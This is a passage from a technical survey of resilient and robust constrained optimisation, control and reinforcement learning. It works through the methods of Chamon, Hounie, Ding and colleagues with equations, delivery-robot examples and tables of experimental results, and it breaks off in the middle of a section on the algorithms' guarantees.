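Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, observed that constancy is the natural aim for a device that works in a narrow range of predictable conditions. He argued that persistence matters more for a system that keeps facing unexpected conditions. One of his examples is a small crater lake in Italy, whose biological productivity stayed low for centuries while the surrounding land changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, which seems to have slightly altered the drainage, and the lake rapidly became rich in nutrients.

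Holling (1996) named the two aims in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to its one equilibrium. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before its structure changes. Pursuing constancy can reduce ecological resilience. In east and south Africa, for example, wild herds grazed the grasslands in bursts, which kept deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses alongside more productive ones. Ranchers' cattle grazed steadily, so the productive grasses took over, and a drought could then turn the land to shrub.

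In *Resilient Control*, Chamon, Amice and colleagues (2020) call robust systems "hard to break" and resilient ones "easy to fix". They define a resilient controller as one that responds to a severe shock by modifying its own requirements, where a robust controller would declare failure. They therefore count a change of requirements as resilience, while Holling takes a change of structure as a sign that resilience has run out. They keep the idea from ecology that a system may have more than one workable state, and add a rule for choosing among those states, which a designer needs.

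### Resilient control

The setting is optimal control, in which a planner knows a system's equations and looks for the actions z that minimise a control cost J(z), such as energy used plus deviation from a target. The actions must also satisfy requirements of the form g(z, ξ) ≤ 0, where ξ is a disturbance such as wind or a damaged motor.

A robust plan must meet all the requirements with probability at least 1 − δ. When δ is zero, the plan must work under every possible disturbance. Chamon and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach. First, there may be no such plan, or only one that performs badly even in good conditions. Second, when δ is above zero, the problem doesn't limit how badly the plan fails in the remaining cases.

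The resilient version replaces each requirement with g(z, ξ) ≤ s(ξ), where the slack s(ξ) is a relaxation that can differ from one disturbance to another. Nobody could set all these slacks by hand, so the designer supplies a violation cost h(s) instead. Write J\*(s) for the lowest control cost attainable with slacks s, and f(ξ) for the probability density of the disturbance. The slacks are in balance when, for every ξ,

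−∂J\*/∂s(ξ) = f(ξ) · h′(s(ξ)).

The left side is the improvement in performance from one more unit of slack under that disturbance. The right side is the extra penalty for violation, weighted by how likely the disturbance is. Chamon and colleagues prove that the slacks satisfying this condition are those that minimise J(z) plus the expected value of h(s(ξ)), so a planner can find the plan and the slacks in a single optimisation. If h is quadratic, each slack is proportional to the requirement's multiplier divided by the likelihood of the disturbance. Requirements that are hard to meet under rare disturbances are therefore relaxed the most.

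As an example, suppose the delivery robot's designer wants an average cost of at most 3 on dry days and at most 3 on icy days. One day in ten is icy, and ice multiplies the cost of every route by four. The robot must choose its mix of routes before it knows the weather. The violation cost is h(s) = s².

| Rule | Reward | Cost on dry days | Cost on icy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the limit in all weather | no such policy | – | – |
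| Meet the limit with probability 0.9 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Pay s², ice on 1 day in 10 | 4.06 | 1.69 | 6.75 |
| Pay s², ice on 1 day in 20 | 6.88 | 2.63 | 10.5 |

Even route C costs 4 on ice, so no mix of routes meets the limit in all weather. A planner allowed to exceed the limit one day in ten ignores the ice and always takes route B. With the quadratic price, the robot takes B on about a third of its trips and C on the rest, and exceeds the limit by 3.75 on icy days. At that point, the gain from more slack equals its price. One more unit of slack on icy days would allow a quarter of a unit more cost on dry days, worth 0.75 in reward, but would also add 0.1 × 2 × 3.75 = 0.75 to the expected price. If ice were half as likely, the slack would double.

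The same rule can relax a requirement that the robot could have met. If ice only doubled the costs, a mix with a dry-day cost of 1.5 would stay within the limit in all weather and earn 3.5. Under the quadratic price, the robot would instead always take route B, earn 8, and have a cost of 6 on ice. Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that the slacks need not be zero when the original requirements are feasible, and that a resilient controller may break requirements under mild disturbances that do not require it, though they say it does so sparingly. Still, a requirement with a finite price serves as a reference point for measuring violations rather than as a limit in the ordinary sense.

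### Robustness as a fixed price

Chamon and colleagues also prove a link between the two formulations. If the designer applies a fixed penalty whenever any requirement fails, regardless of the size of the violation, the resulting plan solves the robust problem for some failure probability δ. The robust formulation therefore considers only whether a plan breaks a requirement, while the resilient formulation uses a penalty that grows with the violation. In the icy example, the robot cannot avoid exceeding the limit on icy days, so under a fixed penalty it gains nothing by holding down its cost on those days.

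They conclude that the two properties are complementary, and that a designer should treat critical requirements robustly and allow nominal ones to be relaxed. They formulate a problem that combines both kinds of requirement, but it is not convex, and they do not solve it.

Their simulations illustrate the difference. In the first, a shepherd wants to stay near home but must choose where to stand to watch sheep scattered at random inside a circle, and he can see only 90 per cent of the area. The robust shepherd, who may lose sight of a sheep with probability 0.2, moves only as far from home as that target requires. The resilient shepherd goes farther from home to stand at the centre, so that any sheep he cannot see is not far out of sight. Here resilience means accepting worse performance in exchange for smaller violations.

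In another simulation, a half-kilogram quadrotor flies down a hallway towards a target behind a box of unknown mass. The box weighs nothing with probability 0.5, 0.1 kg with probability 0.4, and 1 kg or 10 kg with probability 0.05 each. No single plan works for all four masses, so with δ at 0.1 the robust controller plans for the two lightest and misses the target with the others. The resilient controller may exceed its thrust limit or stop short of the target. It uses extra thrust to push the 1 kg box almost all the way, and gives up on the 10 kg box. It also exceeds the thrust limit early in the flight to save time, even though it doesn't need to.

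Chamon and colleagues point out that if the hardware sets the thrust limit, only the robust plan is practical. The penalty for violations also depended on the units, because it was the sum of squared violations. The thrust limit was 0.005, so using twice the allowed thrust added 0.000025 to the penalty, while missing the target by ten centimetres added 0.01.

In a last simulation, the quadrotor replans at each step of its flight. It plans ten steps ahead, assuming that the most recent wind will continue, and carries out only the first action. When gusts push it towards a wall, it exceeds its thrust limit to stay clear, even though it will then overshoot the safe region on the other side.

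These demonstrations use simulated systems with convex requirements and equations the planner knows, and they don't include success rates over many runs. The proofs also assume that some plan satisfies every requirement with a margin under every disturbance, which, read literally, excludes the disasters that motivated the method.

### Resilient constrained learning

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, moved the idea to supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. The model minimises its average error, or loss, subject to requirements such as a maximum loss on each group of users. In place of disturbances there is now one relaxation sᵢ ≥ 0 for each requirement:

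minimise the main loss, subject to lossᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every i,

where the designer's nominal threshold is already subtracted from lossᵢ, so that sᵢ = 0 means the original requirement. Let P\*(s) be the lowest main loss attainable with relaxations s. It falls as s grows and then flattens, like the reward–cost frontier turned upside down.

The designer chooses a relaxation cost h that is convex and smooth, starts at zero and increases with every relaxation. Hounie and colleagues define a resilient equilibrium as a relaxation s at which h′(s) = −P\*′(s), with subgradients where P\* has corners. If the nominal requirement is easy to meet, relaxing it barely improves the objective, and the equilibrium relaxation is close to zero. If the requirement is barely feasible, a small relaxation improves the objective a lot, and the equilibrium relaxation is larger. If it is infeasible, the equilibrium relaxation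 is large enough to make the problem feasible.

An equilibrium exists whenever P\* is convex. Because the losses are bounded, relaxing the requirements beyond some point gains nothing while h keeps rising, so the sum P\*(s) + h(s) has a minimum. If h is strictly convex, that minimum is unique. P\* is convex when the losses are convex and the model can be any function in a convex class. It is also convex for other losses if no single data point has positive probability and the class allows splicing two functions together. Hounie and colleagues replace the awkward assumption in the control paper with a milder one, that some model meets the requirements with a margin after some finite relaxation.

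At the equilibrium, h′(sᵢ) equals the multiplier λᵢ, which leads to a simple algorithm. Each round trains the model on the main loss plus λᵢ times each requirement's loss, and then updates

sᵢ ← max(0, sᵢ + η(λᵢ − h′(sᵢ)))

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(lossᵢ − sᵢ)).

An infeasible requirement still raises its multiplier at first. But a larger multiplier increases the relaxation, which reduces the measured violation, so the multiplier can settle instead of growing without bound.

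A linear price, h(s) = γs, has a constant slope, so it fixes the multiplier at γ. Hounie and colleagues note that this is the same as adding a penalty with weight γ, provided the solution does not satisfy the requirement with room to spare. They therefore classify the soft-margin support vector machine as resilient learning, since this classical method puts a linear price on each example on the wrong side of a margin.

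### What finite data does to a fixed requirement

A trained network cannot represent every function, and it sees only N examples from each distribution. Hounie and colleagues bound the resulting gap between the ideal value of the resilient problem and the value computed from data by

h(s\* + Mν) − h(s\*) + Mν + (1 + Δ)ξ.

Here ν is how closely the network can approximate any function in the ideal class, M is how sharply the losses can change with the prediction, ξ is the sampling error, and Δ is the larger of the multiplier totals in the exact and sampled problems. The bound holds with high probability. With a sampling error of 0.01, multipliers that total 5 contribute 0.06 to the gap, and a total of 200 contributes about 2. Overly strict requirements therefore make the answer both worse and less reliable. However, the theorem concerns the optimal value and does not guarantee that the trained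 network meets the relaxed requirements.

In one constructed example with four candidate models, the best feasible model sits exactly on the boundary of both requirements. Sampling error shifts these boundaries, so on real data the model almost surely fails one of the requirements and the learner picks a worse candidate, however many examples it has. Relaxing the requirements slightly allows the learner to pick the right model, but relaxing them too much also allows a model that truly violates them. With a quadratic penalty on relaxation, the probability that the learner picks the right model approaches 1 as the data grow. This is a good argument, absent from the control paper, for slightly relaxing requirements even when they are feasible.

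### Experiments on images and on shared models

A classifier is invariant to rotation if turning an image does not change the label it predicts. Hounie and colleagues rotated, shifted or scaled the images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). On every resulting dataset, they required the average worst-case loss to stay below 0.1 separately for rotations, shifts and scalings. Most of these requirements deliberately did not match the data. For instance, the shift requirement covered shifts of up to 16 pixels, although the shifted images had moved by at most 8. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

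| Images | MNIST: no requirement | Fixed | Relaxed | Fashion-MNIST: no requirement | Fixed | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated up to 180° | 94.49 | 94.55 | 95.38 | 77.94 | 84.96 | 85.57 |
| Rotated up to 90° | 96.25 | 96.90 | 97.19 | 81.57 | 85.66 | 86.48 |
| Shifted | 94.64 | 93.74 | 95.21 | 79.23 | 83.61 | 85.06 |
| Scaled | 97.47 | 97.92 | 98.20 | 82.99 | 86.49 | 87.26 |
| Original | 98.45 | 98.74 | 98.86 | 90.20 | 91.02 | 91.55 |

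Relaxing the requirements gave the highest accuracy in every row, by 0.1 to 1.5 points over fixed limits. On shifted digits, fixed limits did worse than no requirements at all. The method also relaxed requirements most for transformations that did not match the dataset, so it identified the requirements that did not suit the data. It is less clear that the quadratic price was needed. When Hounie and colleagues tried other prices on Fashion-MNIST, a linear price did slightly better on all three datasets they tested. Since a linear price amounts to a fixed penalty, these results favour relaxation over fixed limits but not over a well-chosen penalty.

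Their other experiment used federated learning, where many clients train one shared model without pooling their data. The clients' data differ, so a model that is accurate on average may perform badly for some of them. Hounie and colleagues simulated 100 clients and required that no client's loss exceed the average by more than 0.1. They made three of the ten image classes rare by keeping only 10 or 20 per cent of their training images, and spread the classes unevenly among the clients. They then ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients of equal rank. Changes and gaps below are in percentage points of accuracy.

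| Dataset, rare images kept | Ranks that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss | Best–worst gap, fixed | Best–worst gap, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 | 35.8 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 32.0 | 41.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 | 28.6 | 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 45.8 |

Most ranks gained a little and a few lost a lot, while average accuracy rose by at most 0.8 points. Hounie and colleagues present this as the intended behaviour, since a few outliers no longer hold back everyone else. But the requirement was meant to protect clients who are neglected when only the average counts, and the method relaxed it most for clients with many images from the rare classes. With the same price for every client, the method cannot account for a requirement that is hard to satisfy but matters more than the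 others. The designer can change the price. When Hounie and colleagues priced only the largest relaxation, the gap in the third row shrank to 28.1 points, about the same as with fixed limits, but most of the gain in average accuracy disappeared.

### Keeping the limit when the model may be wrong

An agent can also meet its limit in training and break it in use because the environment has changed. Robust constrained reinforcement learning addresses this problem without changing the limit. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues consider a set of possible environments. They look for the policy with the best worst-case reward among policies whose worst-case cost is at most d. A variant applies the worst case only to the cost.

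Their agents act in an ordinary simulator. At each step, the training system also computes where the same action would have led in three altered simulators, for example with a longer pole to balance. The agent learns from the lowest of the resulting reward estimates and the highest of the cost estimates. The multiplier rises whenever the highest cost estimate exceeds d.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested the agents on six tasks, each with nine or ten alterations not seen in training. Agents that were robust in both reward and cost exceeded the limit by 0.10 on average, about half as much as ordinary constrained agents built on the same two learning algorithms (0.18 and 0.19). Their returns were also higher, at 734 compared with 673 for one algorithm and 752 compared with 599 for the other. On one walking task the cost ended far below the limit, and they warn that robust agents can be overly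 conservative. They chose thresholds they knew the agents could meet, so the experiments do not test what happens when d itself is wrong.

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, criticise this method as heuristic because it evaluates a policy in the worst-case environment but then applies an ordinary policy update. The worst-case environment changes with the policy, so the update may not improve worst-case performance. They also note that the zero duality gap that supports multiplier methods in a single environment may not hold across a set of environments.

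Sun and colleagues' own algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization, uses no multiplier. It shares the abbreviation RCPO with an unrelated method by Tessler and colleagues. Each update estimates which environment in the set gives the current policy the lowest reward, improves the policy within a small neighbourhood, and then projects the result back towards policies that meet the limit in every environment. They prove bounds on the worst-case reward and on the constraint violation at every update.

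Robust methods therefore guard against errors in the model of the environment but assume that the limit is correct, while resilient methods guard against errors in the limit but assume that the model, or the data distribution, is correct. In the icy example, a designer using a resilient method who believes that ice comes on one day in twenty when it comes on one in ten will accept twice the slack that her stated price justifies. A designer using a robust method who keeps adding harsher environments to her set, to be safe, may eventually include one in which no policy meets d. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro brought the resilient balance to reinforcement learning in 2023. They kept a single environment and varied only the limits.

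## Searching for the policy and the thresholds together, 2023 and 2024

A designer could use the sensitivity analyses of the early 1990s to find out what she would gain by loosening a limit, but she still had to decide whether to loosen it. Ding and colleagues made that decision part of the optimisation. They released their paper as a preprint in December 2023 and published it at AISTATS, a machine learning and statistics conference, in May 2024.

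They start from nominal limits d₁ to dₘ, one for each kind of cost, and add an adjustable relaxation sᵢ to each. The designer supplies the nominal limits and a relaxation cost h(s) in units of reward. The task is then to find the policy π and the relaxations s that

maximise R(π) − h(s), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ + sᵢ for every i.

The supervised problem of Hounie and colleagues has the same form, except that their relaxations cannot be negative. Here the first guess at a limit may be too loose as well as too strict, so sᵢ can be negative, which tightens the limit.

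Ding and colleagues write the problem with the opposite signs, requiring each expected utility to be at least bᵢ. They subtract (1 − γ)bᵢ from the utility at every step. Discounted over an infinite run, these subtractions add up to bᵢ, so the adjusted expected utility must be at least 0. They then replace the 0 with a perturbation ξᵢ. Lowering ξᵢ by one unit has the same effect as raising a cost limit by one unit, so s = −ξ.

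### A concave frontier from a non-convex problem

Constrained reinforcement learning is non-convex in the policy even when the thresholds are fixed. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and its run ends as soon as it turns right. A policy that always turns left earns 1 and one that always turns right earns 0, so their average reward is 1/2. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction, and it earns only 1/4 on average.

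Averaging the occupation measures (the shares of time spent in each state-action pair) avoids this loss. The robot that always turns right never reaches the second junction, so every visit to that junction in the average ends in a left turn. The resulting policy turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, and it earns 1/2.

This is why the frontier V\*(d + s) stays concave when the search relaxes several limits at once. The set of feasible limits is also convex. For example, if one policy meets limits of 2 and 6 on two costs, and another meets 6 and 2, then some policy meets 4 and 4. Concavity here needs no conditions on the losses or the data, unlike in supervised learning, as long as the search covers all randomized policies.

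The match between the frontier's slope and the multiplier carries over to relaxed limits. Ding and colleagues call λ a geometric multiplier at s if

V\*(d + s) = the maximum over π of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d − s).

In words, a penalty of λ per unit of cost above the relaxed limit, with a bonus of λ per unit below it, gives the same best value as enforcing that limit. They prove that the values of λ with this property are exactly the slopes (subgradients) of the frontier at d + s.

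To see why, sort the policies by the relaxation s′ that each would need. The best policy needing s′ earns V\*(d + s′) and pays λ(s′ − s). If λ is a geometric multiplier, no choice of s′ can give more than V\*(d + s), so

V\*(d + s′) ≤ V\*(d + s) + λ(s′ − s) for every s′.

This inequality describes a straight line with slope λ that touches the frontier at d + s and never passes below it. With several costs, the same argument holds with one λ for each cost.

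### The resilient equilibrium

Ding and colleagues take the resilient equilibrium over from supervised learning. In their setting it is a relaxation s with

h′(s) = λ, where λ is a slope of the frontier at d + s.

When there are several limits, each has its own relaxation and multiplier, and the condition applies to each. The function h must again be smooth, convex and zero at s = 0, and it must not decrease as limits loosen. The paper formally defines h as concave, but this appears to be a slip, since the text just before the definition describes h as convex and the later proofs rely on convexity.

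An equilibrium always exists, for much the same reason as in supervised learning. The difference V\*(d + s) − h(s) is concave, and because utilities lie between 0 and 1, relaxing a constraint by more than 1/(1 − γ) has no further effect on V\*. The difference therefore has a maximum, where the slopes of its two terms match.

The equilibrium relaxation is again unique if h is strictly convex, because the midpoint between two equally good relaxations would then score higher than either. If h is linear, several relaxations can be equally good. For example, if the delivery robot's designer starts from a limit of 0.5 and h adds a penalty of exactly 3 per unit of relaxation, every final limit from 1 to 3 is an equilibrium. Even when the relaxation is unique, several policies may achieve the same reward and cost.

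### The delivery robot's equilibrium

Suppose the nominal limit is 0.5, which no policy can meet, and the penalty for relaxing it by s is h(s) = s². The marginal penalty is then 2s. Between limits of 1 and 3 the frontier's slope is 3, so the equilibrium condition is 2s = 3. The relaxation is therefore 1.5 and the limit becomes 2. The robot takes routes B and C half the time each and earns 5. The next table shows how the marginal penalty compares with the slope as the relaxation changes.

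| Relaxation s | Limit | Marginal price | Reward per extra unit | Reward | Reward minus s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 8 | 1.75 |

A relaxation of 0.5 would make the problem feasible, but the optimal relaxation is larger, because at 0.5 the reward rises by 3 per unit of relaxation and the penalty by only 1. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) propose a method without such a penalty for robots that learn from demonstrations. It drives the policy towards the solution of the closest feasible problem. If "closest" means the smallest change in the limit, the delivery robot would have a limit of 1, always take route C and earn 2. This suits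 a designer who wants to exceed her original limit as little as possible, but she would need a penalty like s² if she were willing to exceed it further for enough reward.

The equilibrium also depends on the nominal limit, which is only a guess. With the price still at s², different guesses lead to these results:

| Nominal limit | Relaxation | Final limit | Multiplier | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
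| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 8.88 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Every guess from 1.5 to 2.8 leads to a limit of 3, the corner of the frontier where the robot always takes route B. A designer who guessed in this range without seeing the frontier would still reach the limit that most designers would choose if they could see it. Below 1.5, the frontier is too steep for a guess to lead to this corner, and any error in the guess changes the final limit by the same amount.

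With one limit and a strictly convex penalty for relaxing it, starting from a guessed nominal limit is never more sensitive to a wrong guess than enforcing the guess directly, and it can be much less sensitive. If the designer raises the nominal limit, the frontier is no steeper at the new position, so the relaxation cannot grow and the final limit rises by no more than the nominal limit did. The penalty can still move the final limit away from a good guess.

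The row for a nominal limit of 5 shows a small case of this. That limit was feasible, but the equilibrium still loosened it, as in the earlier work on resilient control. With h(s) = s², a very small relaxation adds almost no penalty, so every limit that reduces the robot's reward ends up at least slightly looser.

In the last row, the guessed limit is too loose. The formulation allows tightening, but the quadratic penalty never produces it, because the slope of s² is negative for negative s and the frontier's slope is never negative, so the two cannot match. (Strictly, s² also breaks the rule that h must not decrease as limits loosen, since it falls as s rises towards zero, but this does no harm because no equilibrium lies there.) For the search to tighten a limit of 10, the designer would need a penalty whose slope is still positive at s = 0, so that tightening lowers the penalty.

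Hounie and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the objective does not change the equilibrium, which depends only on slopes. Adding 100 to the robot's reward per trip would leave its limit unchanged. Doubling all its rewards would raise the slope between limits of 1 and 3 to 6. With h unchanged and a nominal limit of 0.5, the final limit would then rise from 2 to 3. A designer who rescales the reward during development must therefore rescale h as well to avoid changing the limit unintentionally.

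### Solving for both at once

The equilibrium is defined in terms of the frontier, which a learning algorithm is not given. The algorithm can still find the equilibrium, without tracing the frontier, by solving one constrained problem, which maximises R(π) − h(s) over both the policy π and the relaxation s. For any fixed s, the best policy earns V\*(d + s), so this is equivalent to maximising V\*(d + s) − h(s). Any maximum of that difference is an equilibrium, and the converse holds because the difference is concave, so any point where its slope is zero is a maximum.

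The Lagrangian of the joint problem is

R(π) − h(s) − λ(C(π) − d − s).

The policy and the relaxation appear in separate terms here. For a fixed λ, the policy maximises R(π) − λC(π), which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The relaxation maximises λs − h(s), which requires no training. For h(s) = s², the maximum is λ²/4, at s = λ/2. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes the same separation for a supervised model with one limit for each future time step.

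This extra term stops the multiplier from growing without end when the limit is infeasible. For the robot at a nominal limit of 0.5, the dual function without relaxation is the largest of 10 − 7.5λ, 8 − 2.5λ and 2 − 0.5λ, and relaxation adds λ²/4 to it.

| λ | Dual function, fixed limit | λ²/4 | Dual function with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
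| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | −3 | 25 | 22 |

With relaxation, the dual function has its minimum at λ = 3. The minimum is 2.75, equal to the best reward minus relaxation cost in the robot's first table. The multiplier also gives the relaxation, 3/2.

But knowing the multiplier isn't enough to determine the policy. At λ = 3, routes B and C still have the same penalised reward, so the scalarization fallacy also applies to the joint problem, and an algorithm has to find the half-and-half mixture another way.

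### Strong duality without a feasible first guess

The agreement at 2.75 is an instance of strong duality, another name for a zero duality gap. The proof by Paternain and colleagues for fixed limits requires that some policy be strictly within every limit. A designer who doesn't know whether her limits are feasible cannot check whether such a policy exists, and at a nominal limit of 0.5 none does.

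Ding and colleagues require only that some policy stays strictly within the limits once they are relaxed by some amount. For the robot, route C and a relaxation of 1.5 meet this requirement, because the route's cost of 1 is below the relaxed limit of 2. The designer does not have to use this relaxation or even know it.

With bounded utilities, this condition almost always holds, because every policy normally satisfies the limits by some margin under the largest relaxation in the range. The exception is the extreme case where the nominal requirement is the highest possible utility at every step and no policy earns any utility. The result also covers a nominal cost limit of zero, which the earlier proof excludes. However, the guarantee then applies to the problem with a penalty on relaxation, and the solution to that problem may have a cost well above zero.

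The proof is geometric. Each pair of a policy π and a relaxation s gives a point whose horizontal coordinate is the margin d + s − C(π) and whose vertical coordinate is the net reward R(π) − h(s). The region contains these points and every point that is no higher and no further right than one of them. It is convex because averaging occupation measures averages rewards and costs, and because h is convex. The best net reward in the joint problem is the region's greatest height at a margin of zero.

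Since that point lies on the edge of a convex region, some straight line passes through it with the whole region on one side. The line cannot be vertical, because then no point of the region could have a positive margin, and the assumed pair provides one that does. The line's downward slope is therefore a multiplier λ for which net reward plus λ times the margin never exceeds the optimum. The dual function at λ is then no higher than the optimum, and it can never be lower, so the two are equal.

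For the robot, the line starts at 2.75 and falls by 3 for each unit of margin. Route C with a relaxation of 1.5 has a margin of 1 and a net reward of 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, so it lies on the line.

The same pair gives a bound on the multiplier:

λ ≤ (best net reward − net reward of the pair) / margin of the pair.

When there are several limits, the right-hand side with the smallest margin bounds the sum of the multipliers. For the robot, the bound is (2.75 + 0.25)/1 = 3, which equals the multiplier in this case. With a relaxation of 1 instead of 1.5, the bound would be (2.75 − 1)/0.5 = 3.5. A cap above such a bound is harmless because it cannot exclude the correct multiplier, but when the limit is fixed and infeasible, any cap determines the outcome.

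Like the result for fixed limits, this one applies to a search over all random policies, not just the smaller set a neural network can represent. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) state that when fine-tuning language models, non-convexity in the network's weights prevents strong duality. They switch to an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual linear term. For a large network, the exact equality at the equilibrium is therefore best read as a target, which the trained policy may miss by an unknown amount.

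### Dividing the relaxation among several limits

When several limits conflict, the designer has to decide which of them to loosen, and by how much. Suppose h(s) = α(s₁² + s₂² + …), where α sets the overall price. The equilibrium condition for each limit is 2αsᵢ = λᵢ, so

sᵢ = λᵢ/(2α).

Each limit loosens in proportion to its multiplier, so the limit that reduces reward the most per unit loosens the most. These are the multipliers at the relaxed limits. Multipliers may not exist at the nominal limits, and loosening one limit can change the multiplier of another. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the same rule for training a network whose loss must shrink from layer to layer.

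A hypothetical monitoring robot illustrates the rule. It earns reward for the share of its time it spends in a hall, and it also has to watch two rooms, one near and one far. The cost for each room is the share of time the room goes unwatched, and the nominal limit on each cost is 0.4. Every minute in the far room requires another minute of walking. Meeting both limits is therefore impossible, because the robot would have to spend 60 per cent of its time in the near room, 60 per cent in the far room and 60 per cent walking.

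Loosening the near room's limit by one percentage point frees one point of time for the hall. Loosening the far room's limit by the same amount frees two points, because it also saves walking time. Once the limits are loose enough to leave the robot some time for the hall, the multipliers are 1 for the near room and 2 for the far room. With α = 2.5, the relaxations are 0.2 and 0.4.

| | Near room | Far room |
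|---|---|---|
| Nominal limit on unwatched time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 2 |
| Relaxation | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Final limit | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Share of time watched | 40% | 20% |

The robot spends another 20 per cent of its time walking and the last 20 per cent in the hall. The reward is 0.2 and the relaxation cost is 0.5, for a net value of −0.3. If the designer loosened both limits equally, the best she could do would be 0.3 each, for a reward of 0.1, a relaxation cost of 0.45 and a net value of −0.35.

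The squared penalty keeps the division from becoming extreme. Loosening the far room's limit is twice as valuable, but the near room still gets a third of the total relaxation, because the marginal penalty for each relaxation starts at zero and rises as the relaxation grows.

The rule is efficient, but it depends only on how much each limit reduces the reward. The far room gets half as much attention as the near one because it is harder to reach, which would be a poor division if the far room held the more dangerous equipment. The clients with many rare images in the federated learning experiments fared badly for the same reason. Ding and colleagues put every utility on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes relaxations comparable in size but not in importance. A designer who cares more about one limit has to penalize its relaxation more heavily, using a separate coefficient αᵢ, and the relaxation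 then becomes λᵢ/(2αᵢ).

The number of limits can also be very large. In the 2026 work on language models, Hounie and colleagues give every training example its own limit and relaxation. They reject the simpler alternative of letting a small share of examples break the limit because those violations could be arbitrarily large, the same objection Chamon and colleagues raised against robust plans. They also show that the algorithm does not need to store or update the relaxations, because each one follows from its multiplier. As in the delivery robot's dual function, the penalty for relaxing the limits becomes a term in the squared multipliers.

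## Algorithms, guarantees and experiments for resilient constrained reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues give two algorithms that search for the policy and the relaxations together. Both extend an existing method for fixed limits by adding an update for the relaxations. The first, resilient policy gradient primal-dual (ResPG-PD), produces policies that are good on average over training. The second, its optimistic variant (ResOPG-PD), is meant to make the last policy good as well.

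### Three updates per step

ResPG-PD starts with a uniform policy, and both the multiplier λ and the relaxation s start at zero. At each step, it makes three updates with the same step size η.

The first update changes the policy. For each state and action, let Q be the expected total of r − λc if the agent takes that action now and follows its current policy afterwards. The algorithm adds ηQ to the action's probability. The results usually don't sum to 1, so the algorithm replaces them with the nearest valid set of probabilities. The delivery robot, for example, starts by taking each route a third of the time. With λ at 0, the Q values are the rewards of 10, 8 and 2. A step size η of 0.2 gives 2.33, 1.93 and 0.73, and the nearest valid probabilities are 0.7 for route A, 0.3 for route B and 0 for route C.

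The other two updates have the same form as in the supervised method of Hounie and colleagues, except that s can be negative:

s ← s + η(λ − h′(s))

λ ← λ + η(C(π) − d − s).

The algorithm keeps λ between zero and a cap, and s within the range where s can affect the problem. If s never changes, the algorithm is an ordinary primal-dual method.

All three updates use the values from the previous step and run at the same speed, unlike those in Tessler and colleagues' RCPO. This is simpler, but the policy and the multiplier can oscillate as each responds to the other's last value.

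### The delivery robot, step by step

In a simplified version of the algorithm that is easy to follow by hand, the robot takes the best route for the current λ instead of shifting its probabilities gradually. The nominal limit is 0.5, the relaxation cost is h(s) = s² and the step size is 0.2.

| Step | λ | s | Relaxed limit | Route | Cost minus relaxed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A | 7.5 |
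| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | B | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | B | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.58 | 1.08 | B | 1.92 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 0.84 | 1.34 | B | 1.66 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 1.07 | 1.57 | C | −0.57 |
| 6 | 3.04 | 1.27 | 1.77 | C | −0.77 |
| 7 | 2.89 | 1.37 | 1.87 | B | 1.13 |

At first λ rises quickly because route A's cost is far above 0.5. The relaxation starts to grow one step later, once λ is above zero, and slows the rise of λ. When λ passes 3, the robot switches from B to C. C's cost is below the relaxed limit, so λ begins to fall. At step 7, λ drops below 3 again and the robot returns to B.

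From then on the robot alternates between B and C. The multiplier swings between about 2.9 and 3.1, while the relaxation settles within about 0.01 of 1.5. The simplified algorithm therefore finds the equilibrium limit of 2, but not the corresponding half-and-half mixture of B and C.

### Good averages and bad policies

Ding and colleagues measure ResPG-PD by two averages over the T steps of training. The first is the average shortfall in reward minus relaxation cost, compared with the best attainable value. The second is the average violation,

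max(0, average of C(π) − d − s over all steps),

added up over the limits. The maximum is outside the average, so a step that stays well within the relaxed limit can cancel one that breaks it.

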